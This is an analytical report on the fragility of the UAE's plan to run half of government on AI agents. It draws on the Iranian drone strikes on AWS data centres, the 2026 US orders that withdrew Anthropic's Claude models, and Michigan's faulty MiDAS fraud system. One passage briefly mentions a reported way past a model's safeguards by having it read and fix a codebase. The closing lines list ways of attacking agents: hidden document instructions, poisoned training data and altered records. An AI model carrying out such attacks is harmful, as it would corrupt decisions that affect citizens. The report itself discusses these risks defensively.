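Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan after a cabinet meeting on 23 April. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* says ministries are to redesign their policies and procedures around AI to cut costs and provide faster services. The plan covers the federal government, but each of the seven emirates also has its own government. Abu Dhabi had already aimed to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

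The official announcements give no method for measuring half of government, and their wording varies. In April the target covered "sectors, services, and operations". By November it covered operations, services and procedures, which would move to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A procedure that an agent only supports might count as much as one it carries out alone.

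Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and five of them, such as visa renewals, bring in 80% of its applications. If it gave agents 50 rarely used services, it would meet the target while people still did most of the work. If it instead gave them only the five busiest, it would report just 5% of its services as automated, but it would depend on AI for most of its work and be far more exposed to an outage.

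### First services, training and incentives

On 18 May the cabinet approved the first list of services to move to agents, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* does not name the individual services. The cabinet also launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to use AI agents. Nine technology companies are supporting it, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). The published descriptions do not mention training staff to work without the agents.

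The government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on the measures Sheikh Mohammed listed: "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". An official who spends three months rehearsing a manual fallback will look slower than a colleague who does not, unless the assessment gives credit for the rehearsal.

Under the May framework, each minister or head of an organisation leads a team that sets targets and indicators for the change. A team could include recovery time among them, but the indicators the government has announced concern efficiency and productivity.

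### From "without human intervention" to "human leads"

In April Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models can already "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". He was describing what the technology can do, but the stated goal, agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making", was similar. Dubai Protocol's official account of 12 May, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), also refers to models that can make decisions independently. Such autonomy would be the highest of the four levels of automation, at which AI acts without review.

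The first four agents, which the government launched on 20 May, do much less. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes all four as aids to staff. One supports purchasing teams, one helps verify data and review taxes, one finds information for customer-service employees, and one helps technicians solve IT problems.

In August, officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" at a workshop for more than 100 federal staff, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The workshop dealt with strategy, policy and forecasting, so the principle may not apply in the same way to a routine permit. The principle is also vague, because a human might "lead" by approving every refusal of a benefit, or only by setting an agent's goals and watching the totals. Feng and colleagues would call the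 first person an approver and the second an observer.

The language has therefore become more cautious since April, but the government has not published a rule on which decisions a person must approve. Participants at the workshop discussed a way of classifying tasks that could provide such a rule.

### Progress by December 2026

Seven months into the two years, most of the published progress is preparation. In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects to build their own agents. By September the government had surveyed its services and set priorities, and the council that oversees AI policy had let the project move to implementation, according to Middle East AI News. No published figure gives the share of services that agents now handle.

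Two decisions in November would make the system much more centralised. The cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Its National AI Gateway is to provide "a single secure point of access". The cabinet also told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an AI assistant for the public. People will be able to tell Mira what they need in their own language, and it will identify the responsible body, gather information the government already holds and prepare the documents.

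Mira is due to start in March 2027 with services including residency, identity documents, passport renewals and healthcare, and to cover all government services by the end of that year (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). A Sky News Arabia (2026) headline called Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for government services. It is unclear whether existing apps and service counters will close.

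If they do close, Mira could become a single point of failure. In December 2024 Ukraine's Diia app was undamaged but could do little because the registers behind it were down. If Mira went down, the reverse could happen, and nobody could apply for a passport even though the passport office's own system was working.

### Continuity, fallback and suppliers

The official announcements from April to November set no recovery times and do not require a manual fallback or more than one supplier per ministry. They mention business continuity only as a benefit of the technical-support agent.

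In November the cabinet also approved a national framework for managing cyber crises, a security policy and new rules for buying AI. These documents may cover fallback or suppliers, but the announcement gives only their names. The ministries may also have plans that they keep private for security reasons, but outsiders cannot check whether those plans exist. South Korea, by contrast, published its recovery targets and its grading of systems, so reporters could check the police's progress against them.

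Seventeen companies have joined FedAI as partners, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, names five of them: Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE-based Arabic.AI. Having many suppliers helps in an outage only if a service can switch between them, and the government has not said whether its agents will be able to switch. Four of the five named companies are American, so a single order from the US government could affect all four.

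Some of the project's other aims could remove spare capacity. One aim of the August workshop was to eliminate duplicated work between federal bodies, and in April the cabinet replaced separate approaches to service design with a single federal model. Two offices that can do the same job can cover for each other, although such duplication is often wasteful.

### The strikes of 1 March

The strikes followed joint US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

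AWS reported that objects struck the first Emirati site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in Dubai), causing sparks and a fire. Some accounts instead place the strikes before sunrise. The fire department then shut off the site's power supply and its backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters could not safely leave the generators running, and the water they used did further damage.

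### Why two zones out of three were too many

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions, including one in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A fire or power cut in one zone should therefore leave the others working. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, with fast links between them that keep the delay in sending data very short.

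This arrangement can cope with the loss of one zone. Suppose a customer has enough work to fill two zones and spreads it over three, so that each is two-thirds full. If one zone fails, the other two can take on its share, but they will then be full. If two fail, the last zone can carry only half the work. To survive the loss of two, the customer would have to keep each zone no more than a third full, and so pay for three times the capacity it needs instead of one and a half times.

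Many databases also stop accepting changes when only one of their three copies is left, even if the surviving computers have spare capacity. These databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies agree, which keeps the copies consistent. The rule causes an availability failure in order to prevent an integrity failure.

Availability zones protect well against accidents such as fires, which rarely break out in two places at once. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones together, and the same drones could reach every zone in the country. Placing the zones up to 100 kilometres apart therefore could not keep the war from threatening all of them at once.

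AWS first advised customers as if the outage were an ordinary fault. On the afternoon of 1 March, it described a "localized power issue" in one zone and recommended using the other two, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A second zone failed the same day. By the next evening, the software company Red Hat, whose service in the region ran on AWS, was telling its customers to recover from remote backups in another region, "ideally in Europe", according to its *AWS Outage* (2026).

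### What failed and for how long

The outage disrupted AWS's basic products, including rented servers, file storage and databases. It also affected the control panel customers use to manage their systems, which made it harder for them to move elsewhere. A few days later, the storage service was accepting new files more reliably but still could not dependably retrieve old ones, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

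| Date | Days since the first strikes | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Use the other zones in the same region |
| 2 March | 1 | Restoring power and connections will take at least a day |
| 30 April | 60 | Repairs will take several months |
| 15 September | 198 | AWS cannot restore data held only in the first Emirati zone to be hit, or only in Bahrain |

At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Some customers' systems were running normally, but AWS urged all customers to move what they could to other regions and suspended billing, heise online's *After drone attack* reports. Further attacks caused part of the delay. Iran hit the sites several times with drones and missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East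 data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

AWS announced the permanent losses more than six months after the first strikes (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was then still trying to recover the other two Emirati zones, according to a copy of the statement in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. By that time, the region had been out of full service for more than twice the 95 days that South Korea needed after its fire.

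How customers fared depended mostly on where they had kept copies of their data. Most resumed work in other regions. Customers who had kept data only in the first Emirati zone to be hit lost it permanently. In Bahrain, even customers who had spread their data over several zones could lose everything. The damage there affected more than one zone and exceeded what AWS had built its regional services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A government that copied its registers only between zones in one country could also lose every copy.

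### Effects on government, banks and apps

The documented disruption was mostly commercial. The delivery and ride-hailing app Careem, the payments companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake reported problems. So did several large banks, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Tom's Hardware attributes all of these problems to the AWS outage, but The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reports that the banks' apps and telephone lines failed intermittently and that the link to AWS was unclear.

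There is much less evidence about the effects on government. AWS said that the damage impaired services on which businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied, but the published reports do not identify any Emirati government service that stopped or give the length of an outage. Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited. The government may have kept its important systems elsewhere, or it may not have publicised its failures during a war. The case is good evidence that drones can disable a cloud region for months, but it does not show how losing that region would affect a state.

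### Which services depend on which data centres

The UAE government may not have known exactly which of its services were at risk. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, argue in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that most states do not know in detail which critical services depend on which large cloud facilities, or where those facilities are. They consider this a failure of governance as well as a technical one, and argue that existing rules focus on finished products and services, and not enough on the infrastructure these share.

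A ministry can depend on a data centre without knowing it. If it bought data software from Snowflake, it might list only Snowflake as its supplier, yet lose the software when a drone strike set fire to an AWS building. These dependencies are harder to trace because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or of where they run each customer's work. They can also move work between buildings, so a correct list may soon be out of date.

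South Korea's experience suggests that owning the data centre does not solve the problem either. Officials there needed almost two weeks to count the systems lost at their own site. To do better, a government would have to trace each core function through every supplier to a particular building, and do so again as contracts change. The Emirates' survey of its services was an opportunity to do this, but the published summary mentions assessing services and setting priorities, not mapping the data centres behind them.

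### Why Iran may have struck

Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran very likely hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. They suggest three motives, which could all have played a part.

One motive is economic. Gulf states have invested heavily to attract American technology companies and diversify away from oil and gas, and drone strikes damage their reputation as safe places to invest. Hitting American companies could also hurt the US stock market. A second motive is military. These companies work for the US and Israeli armed forces, so Iran may have hoped to disrupt that work or to find out, from the effects of the strikes, where it was being done. The third is to disrupt civilian life. Ordinary people felt the war when they could not make payments or bank as usual.

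Iran's Revolutionary Guard said publicly that it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were doing such work, and they see the strikes mainly as a message to countries and companies that support the US military.

If they are right, an Emirati ministry could lose its systems in a conflict it had no part in, because its data was stored in the same building, or just by the same supplier, as that of someone Iran wanted to hurt. After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Faisal names all four among FedAI's partners.

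### Whether the plan raises exposure

The Emirates depended on data centres before April because the country had spent twenty years moving services online. An attack on certain data centres could have stopped many of those services, whether or not they used AI. The first four agents change this dependence very little, because they assist employees who did the work before and presumably still can without them.

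The announced plan would go considerably further. It would put agents from many ministries on one platform and behind one gateway, so a strike on a few buildings could affect services that now run separately. The agents also need specialised chips, which are harder to replace quickly than ordinary servers. And if the agents make the decisions, as proposed in the April announcement, officials will get less practice at making them. The published material supports the first premise of the fragility argument (concentration) more strongly than the third (the loss of manual work), for which there is little evidence yet.

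The strikes support the second premise, that an adversary can reach the concentrated parts. Iran was also better placed to coerce than Russia was in Estonia in 2007, because its Revolutionary Guard publicly acknowledged its attacks. A promise not to strike again would have had some value to a government that ran on a few data centres, even though it could not restore what had burned.

At the May retreat, the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, warned that governments that are slow to adopt agents risk a widening gap in capability. That is a reason to adopt AI, but not to move half of government to agents in two years without publishing a fallback. The government announced its deadline while AWS's UAE region was still badly damaged, so it must have known about the risk. It may have judged that the ceasefire would hold or that its own infrastructure would be safer than Amazon's.

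### What a sovereign cloud changes

FedAI is meant to be a sovereign cloud, meaning that agents run on infrastructure the government controls, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). The strategy aims to keep at least 90% of the government's agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure.

This would let the government decide who shares its buildings, and so avoid sharing them with a foreign army. It would know where its systems run, which would make the mapping that Jarnecki and Sylvia recommend much easier. A foreign supplier would also find it harder to switch the agents off, although that depends on who supplies the models, the software and the updates.

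It would do little against drones. Jarnecki and Sylvia point out that the strikes challenge the idea that a country can achieve sovereignty by keeping data within its borders, because the data is then exposed to whatever happens to the country. Drones can reach a government data centre near Dubai as easily as an Amazon one, and an enemy may want to hit it even more.

A purely national cloud could even make recovery slower. AWS's customers could move to Europe because AWS already ran much the same products there. If FedAI runs only in the Emirates, ministries would have to find suitable chips abroad and rebuild the platform on them before any agent could work again. They would also need copies of the registers. The announcements do not specify how many sites FedAI will have or whether any will be outside the country.

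## Loss of the AI model itself: the United States orders of 2026

The drones that hit the Emirates disabled the buildings where software runs, but a state can also lose an AI model while its power, networks, data centres and registers keep working. The US government caused two such losses in 2026. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Both cases involve AI directly, but they are still evidence by analogy about services in which AI makes the decisions, because most of the known government users used Claude to assist staff.

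### Two models switched off in an evening

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public only on 9 June, according to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled model, and has safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing its hacking abilities.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The only sure way to comply was therefore to turn both models off for all customers.

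The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and called the order a misunderstanding. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, and the published reports do not include the government's evidence.

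Anthropic's other models stayed available. They included Claude Opus 4.8, which was less powerful than Fable 5 but still recent (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A customer whose software could switch models might have been working again the same evening.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had received permission to bring back Mythos 5 in part a few days earlier, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it had disappeared. It now passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company. A ministry that had tested Fable 5 before it disappeared would therefore have had to test it again.

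### Public bodies affected in June

The only specific claim about public services came from Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Nolan's article does not name a hospital or describe any treatment that stopped. Anthropic cut off all its customers, so any American agencies using the models would have lost them too, but the published accounts do not identify any such agency.

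The June order is strong evidence that a supplier's home government can remove a model worldwide within hours. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which is too short a time for a hospital or ministry to build a service on it and get that service approved. The order is therefore a poor guide to the harm that removing a model would cause if public services had relied on it for a year.

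### Reactions in France, Britain and the EU

European politicians treated the order as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can end overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. British reactions focused more on defence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told reporters that the most capable models now help decide who wins wars, and Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised British regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

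The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) three days after the order. The note calls the cut-off a further step towards making such restrictions normal. It also warns that companies and governments are using talk of existential risk to justify locking down the best models, at the expense of open-source AI. The council wants Europe to create a real market for its own AI products, reserve computing power for European developers, attract engineers from abroad and do its own research on the most advanced models.

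These proposals would take years, too long to help a ministry that lost its model next month. One order that lasted 18 days also does not establish a norm. But the council's concern about dependence is well founded. According to EU figures cited by Nolan, the bloc relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing.

The European Commission had proposed a remedy on 3 June, nine days before the order. Its technological sovereignty package is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and attract an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission has not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

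A supplier's home government is better placed to coerce other states than Iran was, because it can undo the harm, as the Commerce Department did when it restored Fable 5 with a notice. There is no sign that Washington wanted anything from foreign governments in return in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage for a while but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI.

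### The ban on Anthropic in federal agencies

The February order grew out of a dispute over contract terms. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces the post in which Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work.

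Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude before the six months were up. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended it on its shared AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March.

The Department of Health and Human Services rolled out Claude to all its staff in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. On the day of the order, the department announced that it would disable Claude. Three days later, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which a department would normally want to do before turning a system off. The low price probably contributed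 to the problem, because a $1 tool can come into wide use at an agency before anyone has planned how to work without it.

The known civilian uses were modest. Staff at the Commerce Department used Claude for analytical reports and charts, a national laboratory was trying it for coding, and the border agency had it as one of several systems for summarising documents. The published accounts include no case of a benefit, permit or payment stopping.

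The armed forces had more trouble. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified networks, but Claude was the first model on the classified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were behind in specialised government uses. In March, sources told Air Force Times (2026) that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran despite the designation. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition for those operations.

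The longest estimate comes from Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, who told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system on classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months. This is a general estimate, not a measurement of how long the military took to replace Claude. If it is right, a user who obeyed the six-month deadline would then have gone another 6 to 12 months without a certified replacement.

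### The legal position in December 2026

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and permanently blocked agencies from carrying out the ban. Agencies may still end their contracts with the company for lawful reasons.

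An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied a broader law from 2018, which the majority read as covering a supplier that restricts how its product works, even if it does so with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

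Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, writes that the September ruling lets the Pentagon "continue to remove" the models, which suggests the removal was unfinished almost seven months after the order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

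An agency that wanted Claude had it in February, lost it within days, could legally use it again about a month later, and had to wait until August for the trial court's final ruling. An official planning a service that will run for ten years has to allow for such political and legal changes as well as for fires.

### What replacing a model involves

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. The magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the hard part comes afterwards, because staff have to separately disconnect each tool built around the old model.

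Suppose a benefits office loses the model it uses to read claims. To start using a new one, it first needs a contract, user accounts and a secure connection. Then it has to revise its prompts, the model's written instructions, which staff have usually adjusted over months to correct the old model's recurring errors. The new model might write dates in another order or leave a field blank where the old one wrote "unknown", and the payment software that receives its answers could reject them or, worse, misread them.

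Testing comes next. At the Pentagon, according to the District Court, evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and an agreed baseline. Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many cases. If the old model decides 2% of claims wrongly and the new one 3%, the office would have to test each model on about 3,800 claims with known correct answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 100,000 claims a year, the new model would make 1,000 more wrong decisions a year.

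Security approval can take longer than all the technical work. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

Staff also have to change how they check answers. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look, and Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. An office that switches in an emergency could therefore turn an availability failure into an integrity failure. This is harder to prevent because the most experienced users may also be the most confident.

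### Which backup covers which loss

A government can prepare a backup model in three main ways, and the two orders would have affected them differently.

| Backup | Newest models withdrawn, as in June | One supplier banned, as in February | All suppliers from one country cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Model from a second supplier | Works | Works | Works only if the supplier is from another country |
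| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

"Works" assumes that the office has already tested the backup with its own prompts and tools.

The defence company Lockheed Martin best shows the benefit of having several suppliers. It expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The company made this forecast in the week of the ban and had an interest in reassuring its customers, and no later account confirms it. The Pentagon drew the same lesson. Hours after the ban it had a deal with OpenAI for its classified networks, and by mid-March it was preparing to use several models there.

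A second contract alone does not provide failover. The benefits office could send the second model 50 of the about 400 claims it handles each working day and have officials check the results. It would then collect the 3,800 test cases in 76 working days, and its staff would learn the second model's weaknesses before they had to rely on it. This costs money every day, and the office may never need the second model. It also protects the office less than it seems to if both models tend to make the same errors.

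For governments outside the United States, such as the Emirates, which has American partners, the nationality of suppliers matters more than their number. Anthropic warned in June that applying the Commerce Department's standard to the whole industry would halt essentially all new model releases.

### Open-weight models as a backup

With an open-weight model, the state holds the files and the maker cannot withdraw them. A government with enough bargaining power might get similar protection from a closed model. The California court found that once Claude was installed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see it, change it or shut it down, whereas Fable 5 ran as a service that the company could turn off. But few governments have the Pentagon's buying power, and even those that do would still need the supplier for new versions.

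Open-weight models are also weaker than the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The claims a ministry handles are more like the questions on a private test, so the ministry should probably expect the longer lag.

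Even ten months is a small loss for many tasks. A model that could sort housing claims well in February can still do so in December, and the ministry mainly needs to know whether the backup sorts them accurately enough. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the University of Oxford, makes a related argument for Europe as a whole. She told Nolan that smaller models need less electricity and smaller data centres, and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points is worth racing to close.

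Hardware is the more serious obstacle, because most governments in the OECD survey did not report having suitable chips, and a ministry cannot buy and install them in a week. The ministry could choose a smaller model, keep only enough chips for its most urgent work, or arrange in advance to use computing power abroad. It also needs people who can run and repair the model, since it may have no supplier to call.

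### Whether losing the newest model matters

Some might reply that this isn't very alarming, because public services don't need the newest model. A benefits system running on Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected on 12 June. Officials are also likely to choose older models for important work, since testing and security approval take months. Export controls based on hacking ability will usually apply to the most capable models first.

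Keeping to an older model is a good safeguard against an order like the one in June, but not against one like February's, which covered all of Anthropic's models. An agency that used an older Claude model lost it along with everyone who used the latest.

A model also becomes less useful as it ages. Suppliers may stop offering it, the law may change, and attackers may learn how to trick it. The Pentagon faced a version of this problem in court in Washington. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", and the appeals court replied that the company still shapes each new version, while the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges were considering an army that competes with other armies, and an office that issues parking permits could keep using the same model for much longer.

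Cyber defence is closer to the army's situation. If attackers use the newest models to find flaws in a government's software, defenders with a model six or seven months older may find the same flaws too late, so losing the newest model for 19 days could do real harm. For benefits and permits, the much greater risk is losing every model the state has tested. An agency can check for that risk before any order arrives by switching off its main model for a day.

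## Systems that keep running and decide wrongly: Michigan's fraud software and attacks on AI agents

An integrity failure, in which a system keeps running but decides wrongly, can go unnoticed for much longer than the loss of an AI model. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud based on software findings, usually without an official reviewing them. The state later reversed most of these findings.

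The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) offers evidence about AI agents by analogy, because it was not AI in today's sense and nobody attacked it. The analogy is close for how an integrity failure spreads when nobody checks the decisions, but weaker for what causes the failure, because MiDAS applied rules that people had written. AI agents could also fail by accident, but they give adversaries new ways to make them fail.

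### Why Michigan automated its fraud decisions

The agency adopted MiDAS after a financial crisis. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3% in the recession and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private companies to build a system to check eligibility and catch fraud, and cut staff around the same time.

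According to GovTech, MiDAS decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some that dated back to 2007. Staff were also busy with a backlog of older cases. A September 2014 report found that these made up a third of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because their data came from a previous system.

Many of the errors came from the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have hidden earnings in weeks when she had none. This leads to a false finding of fraud even though her claim and her employer's report are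 both accurate.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. In May 2017, the State of Michigan (2017) reported that the practice accounted for 72% of the reversals so far in a batch of about 28,000 cases.

### How many findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known error rate, 93%, from the state's first review. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest figures, which cover fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

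| Cases in the final review | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The software alone therefore issued about 60 fraud findings a day on average, and about 50 of them were wrong.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. Carr gives about 40,000, but in February 2017 the State of Michigan (2017) gave that number as the count of people whose cases were then under review. The state eventually reversed about 44,000 cases, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), and some people had more than one case.

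A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The state said that in most of these cases people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the excess, but they would not have owed a fraud penalty.

The investigators did better than the software alone, but the state still reversed almost half of the findings they were involved in, which is a warning for any government that relies on human review. A likely reason is that they were looking at the same averaged wages as the software. Staff also played some part in the batch of 28,000 cases, where averaging was the main reason for reversals.

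### Twenty-two months before the agency stopped

South Korea's government knew its systems had failed on the night of the data-centre fire, and it restored all of them in 95 days. By contrast, Michigan's agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases alone for 22 months and finished reviewing its decisions two years later.

Many of the accused must have realised that the findings were false, but few managed to challenge them. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals confirmed fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the appeals overstate the error rate for all cases,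 but the agency should still have investigated at once when so few confirmed fraud.

Meanwhile, the state collected the money by seizing people's wages and tax refunds without due process, according to its announcement of a settlement with some of them (State of Michigan, 2022). Carr writes that people lost homes and went bankrupt, and that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the findings when lawyers challenged them.

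In 2017 the agency began refunding $20.8 million. A class action that began in 2015 ended in January 2024, when a judge approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state also decided to spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An adversary could cause similar errors in AI agents by hiding instructions in the documents they read, corrupting their training data, or altering the records they rely on.

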